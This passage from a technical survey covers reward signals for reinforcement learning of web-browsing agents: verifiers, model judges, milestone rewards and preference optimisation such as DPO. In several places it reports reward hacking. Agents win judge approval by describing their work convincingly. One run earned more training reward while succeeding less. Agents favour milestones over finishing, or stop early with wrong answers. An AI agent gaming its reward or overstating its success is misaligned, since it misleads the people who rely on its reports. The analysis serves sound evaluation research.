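On a self-hosted site, researchers can write a program, called a verifier, to check each task, as in WebArena. For the hotel task, the verifier would search the site's database for a booking of a refundable double room on the right dates for under €150 a night, and return 1 if it found one and 0 if it didn't. Hu and colleagues value such checks because anyone can reproduce and audit them, and because an agent can't pass them just by giving a plausible account of what it did. They also warn that the checks only approximate the real task.

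Somebody has to write each check, and outsiders can't query the database of a site such as Booking. Yang and colleagues list the rewards used in a dozen earlier projects, and all of those that ran RL on live websites used a model as a judge.

Programs also reject many successful sessions. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 sessions by agents built on four models, across five benchmarks that include WebArena and WorkArena. Six experts marked the sessions as successes or failures, and when two experts labelled the same session, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The benchmarks' own programs passed only 55.9% of the sessions that experts marked as successes, a measure called recall. Their precision, the share of passed sessions that experts also marked as successes, was 83.8%.

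The results depend heavily on how precisely a task defines success. According to a breakdown by Xue and colleagues, the programs recognised 91.9% of successes on WorkArena's basic tasks, 53.8% on WebArena and 38.5% on the longer tasks of WorkArena++. About a fifth of the passes on WebArena were also wrong, which can happen when a program compares only final answers and so passes a lucky guess.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same tendency on desktop tasks when it audited the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for agents that operate a whole computer. It reports no wrong passes, while one annotator found 37 wrong rejections and the other found 35. In one wrongly rejected attempt, the agent did the job with typed commands instead of clicks. In another, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D after an ambiguous instruction, but the script checked only column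 C.

The effect on training depends on which attempts the program rejects. If it requires "€132.00" and the agent always writes "132 euros", every attempt scores 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If it accepts one valid route and rejects another, training steers the agent towards the route that the task's author had in mind. Some tasks are broken because the site's data is out of date or the harness blocks a necessary step. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates broken tasks from wrong rejections and genuine failures. These are hard to tell apart, and when GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet labelled the same 150 sessions, they disagreed about the verdict or the category in 74 of them.

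### Judges that read the session

On live websites, the reward usually comes from a prompted judge, a general-purpose model instructed to grade sessions. In OpenWebRL, GPT-4.1 receives the task, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the agent's actions with the text feedback on each. It returns SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. Simple rules run first. A session that reaches the step limit, crashes or ends without an answer scores 0 without a call to the judge, and one that ends because the agent kept producing malformed actions scores −1. If the judge times out, the trainer can leave the session out of the update. A typical run makes about 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each.

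The judge sees only part of the evidence. If the agent opened the cancellation terms ten steps before the end, none of the three screenshots shows them, and the judge has to rely on the agent's claim that the room is refundable. Lù and colleagues found that a judge built on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when it saw the final screenshot and 60.7% when it saw neither the screenshot nor the page's text. Most of its verdicts evidently didn't depend on the page, so an agent may be able to score well by describing its work convincingly.

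The table compares several evaluators on the AgentRewardBench sessions. WebJudge is the judge that Xue and colleagues developed for Online-Mind2Web.

| Evaluator | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own programs | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.3 judge reading summaries of page changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o judge reading the final page as text | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7 | 71.2 |

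None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested reached a precision of 70%, so even the best was wrong about three in ten times when it judged a session successful. These judges err mostly by accepting failures, whereas programs err mostly by rejecting successes. Side effects were even harder to judge. When the GPT-4o mini judge reported that an agent had done something unnecessary and potentially harmful, it was right only about 7% of the time, so a reward based on such reports would mostly penalize sessions in which the agent had done no such thing.

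Later results are better, though they don't all use the same measure. With the o4-mini model, WebJudge reached 81.2% precision on WebArena but only 58.0% recall, much like the programs. *ANCHOR* (2026), a project that generates training sessions for graphical-interface agents, found that its judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 sessions. But agreement alone is a weak measure of false passes. If 80% of the sessions in a sample are successes, a judge that passes every session agrees with people 80% of the time.

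*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how often judges pass failed sessions. The original WebVoyager judge passed at least 45% of them and WebJudge at least 22%, while the paper's own Universal Verifier passed 1–8%. Rosset and colleagues credit the combined effect of their design choices, but the lower rate may partly reflect a stronger model, since the Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2 and the older judges on GPT-4o and o4-mini.

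Their system first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because when one call to a model both wrote and scored the criteria, the model tailored them to what the agent had done. The system then compares every screenshot with every criterion and examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so evidence from the middle of a session still counts. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in the basket. Early versions invented requirements that the user never stated, or deducted points several times for one mistake. Better criteria alone brought about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

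### Why false passes hurt most early in training

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful sessions and wrongly passes 10% of failed ones. If $p$ is the agent's true success rate, the share of passes that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}.$$

| True success rate | Successes passed, per 1,000 sessions | Failures passed, per 1,000 sessions | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
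| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but a weak agent fails more often, so a larger share of the judge's passes are wrong. This is another reason for a warm start. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the untrained Gemma 3 12B model completed 6.4% of WebArena-Lite tasks and its SFT version completed 30.9%. With the judge in this example, 38% of the passes given to the untrained model would be correct, compared with 80% for the SFT version.

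Rosset and colleagues' measurements suggest how real judges would do. If 20% of attempts actually succeed, a judge that passes 45% of failures is right in at most 36% of its passes, even if it catches every success. If it passes only 8% of failures, the maximum is 76%.

GRPO makes the judge's errors more harmful because it compares attempts within a group. A perfect judge would give eight failed attempts the same reward, so the group would have no effect on the model. The judge in the example has a 57% chance of passing at least one of the eight, and if it passes only one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. If every task had a 5% success rate, about 38% of groups would contain no real success and still change the model. At a 20% success rate, about 10% would.

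Real judges make systematic mistakes, which do more harm than random ones. If a judge tends to accept answers that list every requirement and declare it met, an agent can earn passes on any task by writing such answers, and it can learn to do that long before it learns to book hotels. Early in training, there are also few real successes to counteract this. Random mistakes would partly cancel out. The average score would be $0.1 + 0.8p$, which still rises with the true success rate $p$, so over enough sessions the policy gradient would point in the right direction, though it would be weaker and noisier.

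The balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections reverses later in training. Once the agent succeeds 90% of the time, half of this judge's rejections are wrong. These wrong rejections probably do less harm, because the agent has already learned a route that works and keeps getting rewarded for it.

Hu and colleagues describe several ways to reduce false passes. ZeroGUI queries its judge several times and passes a session only if every verdict is a pass. If the mistakes were independent, three queries would cut false passes from 10% to 0.1% and still pass 73% of successes. But the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes when given the same screenshots, so the real benefit must be smaller. ProRe lets the judge gather its own evidence in the live environment, and SmartSnap trains the agent to save screenshots that show it did the task.

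### Trained judges

A team can also train a model specifically to judge. WebRL's outcome model reads the instruction, the agent's action history and the final page, and answers YES or NO. Hu and colleagues report that this model learned from the agent's own sessions, which leaves fewer unfamiliar behaviours for the agent to exploit. They add that keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time is still unsolved.

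Wang and colleagues reused this judge to train a different agent and found a typical weakness. When a session ended on the right page, the judge tended to pass it without checking the details of the answer. For example, if a user asks for the total of an invoice, the judge may reward an agent that opens the right invoice but reports the wrong number. Wang and colleagues also found that all the trained agents they examined became more likely to stop and answer before they had enough evidence.

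OpenWebRL trains a cheaper judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, to reproduce the explanations and verdicts of its prompted judge, GPT-4.1, on 12,500 varied sessions. At 1.3 cents each, those labels would cost about $160 once, compared with about $545 for every training run that uses GPT-4.1.

On 500 held-out sessions from different stages of training, the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. This measures how well it imitates GPT-4.1, including GPT-4.1's mistakes. The copy's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.1%. Together, the two figures imply that GPT-4.1 judged about 60–70% of the sessions successful, so the test shows less about how well the copy would judge a beginner agent that nearly always fails.

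The copy had a precision of 72.8% and a recall of 72.5% when measured against human labels on AgentRewardBench. WebJudge-7B, a trained version of WebJudge, had a precision of 75.7% and a recall of 58.0%. Yang and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because the AgentRewardBench sessions lack the text feedback that their judge normally receives and include actions that were not in its training data.

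The more important test of the judge is how well an agent trained with it performs. The agent trained with the copy averaged 68.3% across the three live benchmarks, and the one trained with GPT-4.1 averaged 68.4%. But the copy's agent scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, though the DeepShop gap is only seven tasks.

Yang and colleagues also tried using Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model not trained for judging, as the judge. The agent earned a higher training reward than in the other runs, but its final success rate on Online-Mind2Web was far lower, a clear case of reward hacking. The distilled judge has the same number of parameters and didn't cause this problem, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

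Choosing among these runs by training reward alone would have selected the worst one. The gap became visible because a different judge, GPT-4.1, scored the evaluation. That comparison couldn't have exposed an agent that had learned to fool GPT-4.1. The official benchmark scores are a better check on the main agent because other models judged them. Under o4-mini, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 47.0% after SFT to 67.0% after RL, so it's unlikely that the agent merely learned GPT-4.1's quirks. It could still have learned to exploit weaknesses that both judges share.

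### Rewards for intermediate steps

A more accurate judge still gives only one score per session. Step rewards add information about the agent's progress during the session. In MiRA, the subgoal method from Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and the first page and divides the task into milestones, usually four. For example, the milestones for finding an invoice's total are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and identify the total. The same model then checks which milestones the agent has reached at each step.

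The milestones become a progress score between 0 and 1. If the agent reaches milestone $j$ of $K$ at step $t_j$ and the next one at step $t_{j+1}$, its progress at a step $t$ in between is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t-t_j}{t_{j+1}-t_j}\right).$$

With four milestones, the first at step 2 and the second at step 6, progress at step 4 is 0.375. The last stretch runs to the end of the session, so that checking and submitting count as progress too. A model called the potential critic learns to predict these scores from successful sessions. Its estimate, $P$, then changes the reward at every step:

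$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,\big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the usual end-of-session reward and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. Moving from step 4 to step 5 in the example adds 0.0625 to progress and, with $\alpha = 0.3$, about 0.019 to the reward. If the agent opens an irrelevant page and $P$ falls, it loses reward.

MiRA scored 43.0% on WebArena-Lite. The fairest comparison is with WebRL trained on the same Gemma 3 12B model for the same number of phases, which scored 35.1%, or about 13 fewer tasks. On all 812 WebArena tasks, MiRA scored 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%. Without the potential critic, MiRA's WebArena-Lite score fell to about 35%, so the gain seems to come from the milestones. The gain was much smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, where MiRA scored 41.2% and WebRL 38.8%, each with a standard error of more than a percentage point. All these tests used the same family of websites.

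Milestones are an imperfect guide to success. In a validation test, 21% of sessions that completed every milestone still failed, and 40% of successful sessions missed at least one, sometimes because the agent took another valid route. An agent that completes three of the four milestones and then fails still earns up to $0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.225$ before discounting. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it earns up to 0.6, which is more than half the reward for succeeding.

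Wang and colleagues tested several weights in a shorter experiment:

| Weight of progress, $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 30.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 |

When the progress reward had a weight of 0.5 or more, the agent did worse than with no progress reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent was prioritizing milestones over completing the task. The useful range of weights is evidently narrow, and finding it requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on the milestones.

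An older technique, potential-based reward shaping, avoids this problem in theory. It discounts the next state's potential and sets the potential to zero when the session ends, which cancels the reward for progress and leaves the best policy unchanged. MiRA leaves out the discount and doesn't cancel the progress reward. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, claimed that the milestones were guaranteed not to bias the agent against the real goal. The later version withdraws this claim and states that the progress reward can change which policy the agent learns.

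MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The agent got stuck in about 21% of cases, compared with about 33% for the SFT model, but wrong final answers and premature stops rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues consider this progress, since the agent now reaches the end of more tasks. But a user may find a confident wrong answer worse than an agent that visibly gets stuck.

Process reward models judge individual actions instead of milestones. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one called SurfPRM. It reads the instruction, the text and address of the current page, the earlier actions and two candidate actions. It returns a written explanation and the number of the better action.

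Training such a model requires examples of worse actions, which are hard to label. An action from a successful demonstration can serve as the better one, but an alternative isn't necessarily wrong. Peng and colleagues checked 100 of the supposedly worse actions in the data of an earlier model, WebArbiter, and found that 30 were valid. Many other pairs were too easy. In some, the worse action referred to a button that wasn't on the page, and a model can learn to spot missing buttons without learning anything about the task.

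SurfPRM's data contains more realistic mistakes. Peng and colleagues used successful demonstrations to map how the elements of each website relate to one another, then picked wrong actions from the map. One wrong action clicks 25 February in a calendar instead of 28 January, and another presses the search button before typing anything. A stronger model compared each pair of correct and wrong actions five times, and the team discarded only the 179 of 10,000 pairs for which all five verdicts contradicted the label. In a manual check of 100 pairs from the finished data, 12 of the "worse" actions were valid, so the filter evidently missed most of the mislabelled pairs.

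The best version of SurfPRM picked the better of two actions 86.3% of the time on a test covering three benchmarks. Peng and colleagues then used it to guide GPT-4o on WebArena-Lite. GPT-4o proposed five actions at every step, and SurfPRM chose one through pairwise comparisons. The average success rate across the five sites rose from 31.9% to 46.1%. But on GitLab it fell from 56.3% to 41.2%, probably because code-hosting pages don't look much like the consumer sites in the training data.

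These gains come from choosing better actions while the agent runs, without changing GPT-4o's weights. They don't show how well SurfPRM would work as the reward for RL, which would be a harder test. When SurfPRM chooses among five proposed actions, the most harm it can do is pick the worst one. With RL, the agent could learn over thousands of updates to favor actions that SurfPRM overrates.

Besides a yes-or-no outcome, Rosset and colleagues' verifier gives another kind of partial credit, the share of available points that the agent earned on a list of criteria. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for its process even though the user ends up with nothing. Used as a reward, this score would avoid penalizing good work on a site that blocked the browser. It would otherwise also let agents stop at obstacles without losing points, so the verifier deducts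 points from agents that give up after one failed attempt. It must then judge correctly which obstacles the agent could have overcome.

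## Learning from pairs of better and worse behaviour

A judge that can't reliably score a single browsing session may still be able to pick the better of two. Preference optimisation trains on such comparisons, so it doesn't need an agreed scoring scale, although a wrong comparison harms training just as a wrong score does.

### WebGPT and human comparisons

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to web agents early on. The team trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write long-form answers to questions using a text-only browser. The model searched the web and collected references for its answers, which made the facts easier for people to check. It first learned by imitating people doing the same task in the same browser. People then compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model to predict which one they would prefer.

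A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a number, $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ with probability

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two behaviours with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a behaviour whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives the recorded choices a high probability.

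WebGPT's main system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n selection. People preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, as the technology news site Synced (2021) reported, and to reference answers from a Reddit question forum 69% of the time. The team also ran RL against the reward model, but the main system used only imitation and selection, so RL evidently added too little to justify including it. Selection takes more computation each time the agent is used, because it has to answer every question 64 times. It also suits answering questions better than tasks such as booking a hotel room, which an agent can't complete 64 times to keep only the best result.

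### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the model's weights without a separate reward model or an RL run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it for ordinary text, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. It starts from the usual RL objective, a high reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a single response to a prompt $x$, the objective can be rewritten as

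$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one and doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. WebRL trains towards the same formula, but with an advantage in place of the reward.

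Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because that would mean summing over every possible response. DPO gets around this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and share the same $Z(x)$, which therefore cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

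$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the better response and −1 for the worse one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the better response, and 0.37 times as likely to give the worse one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69. The response probabilities have changed a lot, but the implied rewards still give the correct preference a probability of only 57%, so training keeps widening the gap between the log-ratios. Reaching 90% would take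 a gap of about 22, compared with 2.3 if $\beta$ were 0.95, which is why a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 give the same loss of 0.55, even though the model has become much less likely to give either response. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared. Xiao and colleagues list a bias towards such unfamiliar responses among DPO's known problems.

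DPO is nevertheless far simpler to run. It keeps two models in memory, while the classic pipeline with a reward model and PPO keeps four. The original paper found that DPO matched or beat PPO-based methods with almost no tuning, but left open how well the trained model generalises to unfamiliar inputs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that DPO generalises worse and is more sensitive to wrong labels. They recommend it for well-defined tasks with clear preferences and RL for long tasks, but many browsing tasks are both well defined and long.

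### When the unit is a browsing session

In a browsing session, the websites' responses drop out of the log-ratio, as they do in the policy gradient, because they have the same probability under the model and the reference. For a trajectory $\tau$, the log-ratio is a sum over the agent's own responses:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}.$$

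A team can therefore apply DPO to stored sessions without modelling the websites or reopening them. However, the derivation carries over exactly only if the sites respond predictably. If a site sometimes times out, the ideal distribution over sessions would contain more sessions in which the page loads than the agent can produce, because its actions don't control timeouts.

Sessions also differ in length. Suppose the better attempt at the hotel task takes 8 steps and the worse one takes 20. Raising the log-probability of each good step by 0.1 widens the gap between the two sessions' log-probabilities by 0.8, while lowering each bad step by 0.1 widens it by 2. Much of the training then goes into making the long session less likely. Averaging over steps fixes this imbalance but, as with GRPO, weakens the signal from each step of a long session.

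A harder problem is that the two attempts soon reach different pages. If one selects May and the other June, every later action in the pair responds to a different situation. This adds to the credit problem, because the pair doesn't show what the agent should have done on the June page. Pairing actions from the same state would solve the mismatch, but separate attempts rarely share states for long. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formed pairs from separately sampled attempts at simulated tasks, and 79.3% of the pairs fell within the first fifth of a session. Such pairs teach little about late decisions, such as which room rate to choose.

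### Comparing actions on the same page

Two methods from 2024 avoided the problem by comparing actions on a single page. *WEPO* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) started from Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. At each step, it treats the element that the human demonstrator used as the correct answer and takes three wrong ones from the same page, which requires no extra labelling. It picks wrong elements close to the correct one in the page's HTML tree, since neighbours there tend to have similar functions. For a user who wants a laptop with a 15-inch screen, the pairs would compare the 15-inch filter with others beside it.

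With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, WEPO chose the right element and operation in 63.5% of steps, compared with 55.1% for SFT on the same model. When the wrong elements used in training were picked at random, the figure was 61.1%, so most of the gain came from training on wrong answers at all and a smaller part from choosing hard ones. A separate ranking model first cut each page down to 50 candidate elements, and it sometimes left out the right one, which limited the results. When Liu and colleagues kept only ten candidates but always included the right one, the share of correct steps rose above 85%.

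These figures measure single steps on recorded pages. If steps were independent, an agent that gets 63.5% of them right would finish a seven-step task about 4% of the time. WEPO assumes that every element other than the recorded one is wrong, although a page may have more than one good choice. Its pairs also include no pages that the agent reached through its own mistakes.

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, let the agent find its own mistakes through Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. On each page, the model proposes several actions and ranks them by how useful they seem. The search chooses one, favouring actions that have worked well and actions it has rarely tried. The agent then continues to the end of the task and receives 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the search updates the average success of every action along the path. The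 value of an action $a$ on a page combines both sources of evidence:

$$Q(h_t, a) = \alpha\, Q_{\text{search}}(h_t, a) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{rank}}(h_t, a).$$

Two actions on the same page become a DPO pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. Putta and colleagues tested this on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GPT-4V judged whether each booking had succeeded. The last column of the table shows the results when the agent could also search while doing the task.

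| Training | Success (%) | Success with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | – |
| Filtered cloning on 600 successful sessions | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| Cloning, then DPO on whole sessions | 71.8 | – |
| Cloning, then DPO on step pairs from outcomes only | 75.2 | – |
| Cloning, then DPO on step pairs from outcomes and rankings | 81.7 | 95.4 |

Cloning contributed 48.6 points of the 63.1-point gain, from 18.6% to 81.7%. Training on step pairs still beat training on whole-session pairs by about ten points, and two-thirds of that lead came from the model's own rankings of its actions.

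In the WebShop simulation, adding step pairs to whole-session DPO raised success by only 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to session length, since a WebShop session averages 6.8 steps and an OpenTable session 13.9. In short sessions, the final outcome is a good enough signal for judging each step. Learning from failures still helped on WebShop. Whole-session DPO raised success from 28.6% to 40.6% according to the paper's text (a figure caption gives 37.5%), while filtered cloning reached only 31.3%. However, the DPO agent almost always chose from the first page of search results.

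Tree search requires the agent to return to a page and try something else, which real websites often don't allow. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes with payments or emails may be impossible to reverse. The results also cover only one site and one kind of task, so the training was task-specific fine-tuning by the definitions above.

### Ranking whole sessions without online RL

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) returned to comparing whole sessions and used many more of them. OffSeeker is a research agent that answers hard questions by calling a search engine and page-reading tools, without clicking through sites. The team started with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and taught it the basic skill through SFT on 33,000 trajectories from stronger models. The resulting agent attempted each question several times, and a judge model scored the attempts for logic, factual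 correctness and overall quality. The team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, giving up to four pairs per question. They kept only pairs whose scores differed, which left about 21,000 for DPO.

According to the paper's subtitle, online RL is not all you need, and the argument is mainly about cost. DPO itself needs no searches, whereas in a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO used about $350 worth of web search calls, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that the search calls for two comparable RL-trained agents cost over $2,900 and over $4,300.

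The agent still had to search while producing the attempts. Making 21,000 pairs at four or fewer per question takes at least 5,250 questions and 21,000 attempts. If each attempt uses 15 searches and 1,000 searches cost $1, as the paper assumes, that comes to about $315, close to the price of the GRPO trial. The saving comes from reuse, because the team has released the pairs and anyone can use them to train other models or repeat a run with different settings.

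DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The paper also lists the scores of two other research agents before and after RL, so the gains from DPO and RL can be roughly compared. GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam are collections of difficult questions, and BrowseComp's questions are about facts that are hard to find.

| Agent and stage after SFT | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | BrowseComp (English) | Humanity's Last Exam |
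|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B, DPO | 47.6 → 51.5 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 | 11.7 → 13.8 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B, RL | 66.0 → 74.1 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 | 23.9 → 30.6 |
| DeepDive, 9B, RL | – | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 | – |

RL improved WebSailor-v2 two to seven times as much as DPO improved OffSeeker, but it barely improved DeepDive. WebExplorer, another RL-trained agent and the same size as OffSeeker, beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks, including BrowseComp-ZH (31.8% against 26.6%), and lost on the other three. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that OffSeeker matches some RL-trained systems with around 30 billion parameters, but its SFT version was already close to them. The SFT version scored 24.2% on BrowseComp-ZH, against 25.5% for the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor.

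These agents differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training method. The team ran a GRPO trial to measure costs, not to train a finished competitor. The evidence supports the claim that good demonstrations and fixed pairs can produce a competitive small agent and that RL adds considerably more where it works well, which is narrower than what the subtitle claims.

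One reason to expect this is that fixed pairs aren't updated when the agent starts making new mistakes. OffSeeker's pairs came from its own SFT version, so at first they corrected errors that the agent really made. But DPO changes the agent. Suppose it learns to distrust the first search result and keeps searching until it fills its context. The old pairs may not contain this error, whereas online RL would produce sessions that show it and score them as failures. Xiao and colleagues report that offline preference training tends to perform worse than online methods, and that researchers have responded by developing versions of DPO that collect new pairs as the model changes. Agent Q also collects new pairs, by alternating between search and training.

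### Pairs from the agent's latest failures

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, collected pairs during training, as the student model failed tasks. The student, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, received a stream of tasks and had one attempt at each. When it failed, GPT-4o could try the same task as its teacher. If the teacher succeeded, the two trajectories became a pair, and the student trained on it before the next task. The current student also served as the reference model for each update, so both the pairs and the reference stayed up to date as the student changed.

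Teacher calls cost money, and many are useless because the teacher fails too. On a stream of MiniWoB tasks, 41 of 87 calls produced no usable trajectory. The system therefore looks up similar past failures and calls the teacher only if the teacher solved enough of them. If there are too few to judge by, it calls the teacher anyway. It also trims each pair to three or four turns from each trajectory. It keeps the teacher's actions to which the student assigns the lowest probability, and the student's own actions that it is most likely to repeat.

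In one task, the agent had to use an autocomplete box to enter an item that starts with "Gua" and ends with "uam". The teacher typed the prefix, chose "Guam" from the list, changed it to "Guaguam" and submitted it. Trimming kept the typing and the edit but dropped the final click, which the student could already do. The student's half of the pair kept the premature submission and the misspelling "Guamau".

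The table shows how many tasks each version completed. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. TimeWarp has longer and more varied tasks than MiniWoB.

| Training | MiniWoB (of 125) | TimeWarp (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 |
| SFT on the teacher's successes | 29 | 17 |
| DPO, full trajectories | 37.5 | 41 |
| DPO, selective calls and trimming | 40.5 | 39 |
| SimPO, full trajectories | 44.5 | 50 |
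| SimPO, selective calls and trimming | 40.5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o teacher | 84 | 73 |

Copying the teacher barely helped on TimeWarp, while contrasting the teacher with the student's own failures nearly tripled success. Calling the teacher selectively and trimming trajectories reduced teacher calls by 22.6% and the student's training compute by 52.1%, averaged over the four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting success as comparable to that from full trajectories. That holds for DPO, which gained three tasks on one stream and lost two on the other, but SimPO lost four on both. Even the best student remained far behind its teacher.

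Fresh pairs help with new mistakes, but the teacher and student still reach different states. The teacher starts each task from the beginning, so it never shows how to recover from the page where the student got stuck. Both benchmarks are also simulations, so a failed first attempt doesn't leave a real booking behind.

### Preferences about how to succeed

The two behaviours in a pair can both be successes. Ko and colleagues observe that DPO can push an agent towards a single way of doing a task. An agent that always shops through a brand's own page, for example, has no fallback when the page is down. Their method, Direct Diversity Optimization, restores a state from the middle of a successful session and lets a much larger model try other actions from there. Each new branch runs to the end and counts as a success or a failure.

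The method trains the agent on pairs of a success and a failure as in DPO. For pairs of two successes, it aims to keep both likely. It sets their target probabilities by moving the reference model's probabilities closer together, by default in proportion to their square roots. For example, if the reference model gives searching by keyword a probability of 0.8 and filtering by category 0.2, the targets are 0.67 and 0.33.

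The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on WebShop and two text-based games, and measured diversity as the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. On WebShop, DPO left the SFT model's success rate at 26% and cut its diversity from 0.17 to 0.12. Using the same branches, the new method raised success to 36% and diversity to 0.22. The team counted purchases that scored at least 0.9 as successes, whereas WebShop usually requires a score of 1. Across all three environments, the DPO agent nearly matched the new method's diversity when its sampling was made more random with a high temperature, but its success rate was nine points lower.

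Diversity seems to help agents recover. In one of the games, Ko and colleagues replaced an action in the middle of a successful run with a different valid one and let the agent continue. The diverse agent still succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO agent. They didn't report this test on WebShop. The method also has to restore the exact state of the environment, which is easy in a game but rarely possible on a live website.

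Pairs can also express what a particular user wants. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies privacy on phone interfaces. Annotators did each of 151 tasks twice, once as a user who puts privacy first and once as a user who puts convenience first. When putting privacy first, they might refuse a permission, open an incognito window or log out at the end. Both versions complete the task, and either can be the better one in the pair, depending on the user's profile.

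The private session in each pair tends to be longer. To compare the two step by step, TIPO fills the gaps in the shorter one with "no action" placeholders. Ordinary DPO would learn partly from these placeholders, and it would give a routine tap the same weight as a refused permission. TIPO instead multiplies the preference margin at each step by a weight based on how much the two actions differ in privacy, and it ignores steps where the preferred session has a placeholder.

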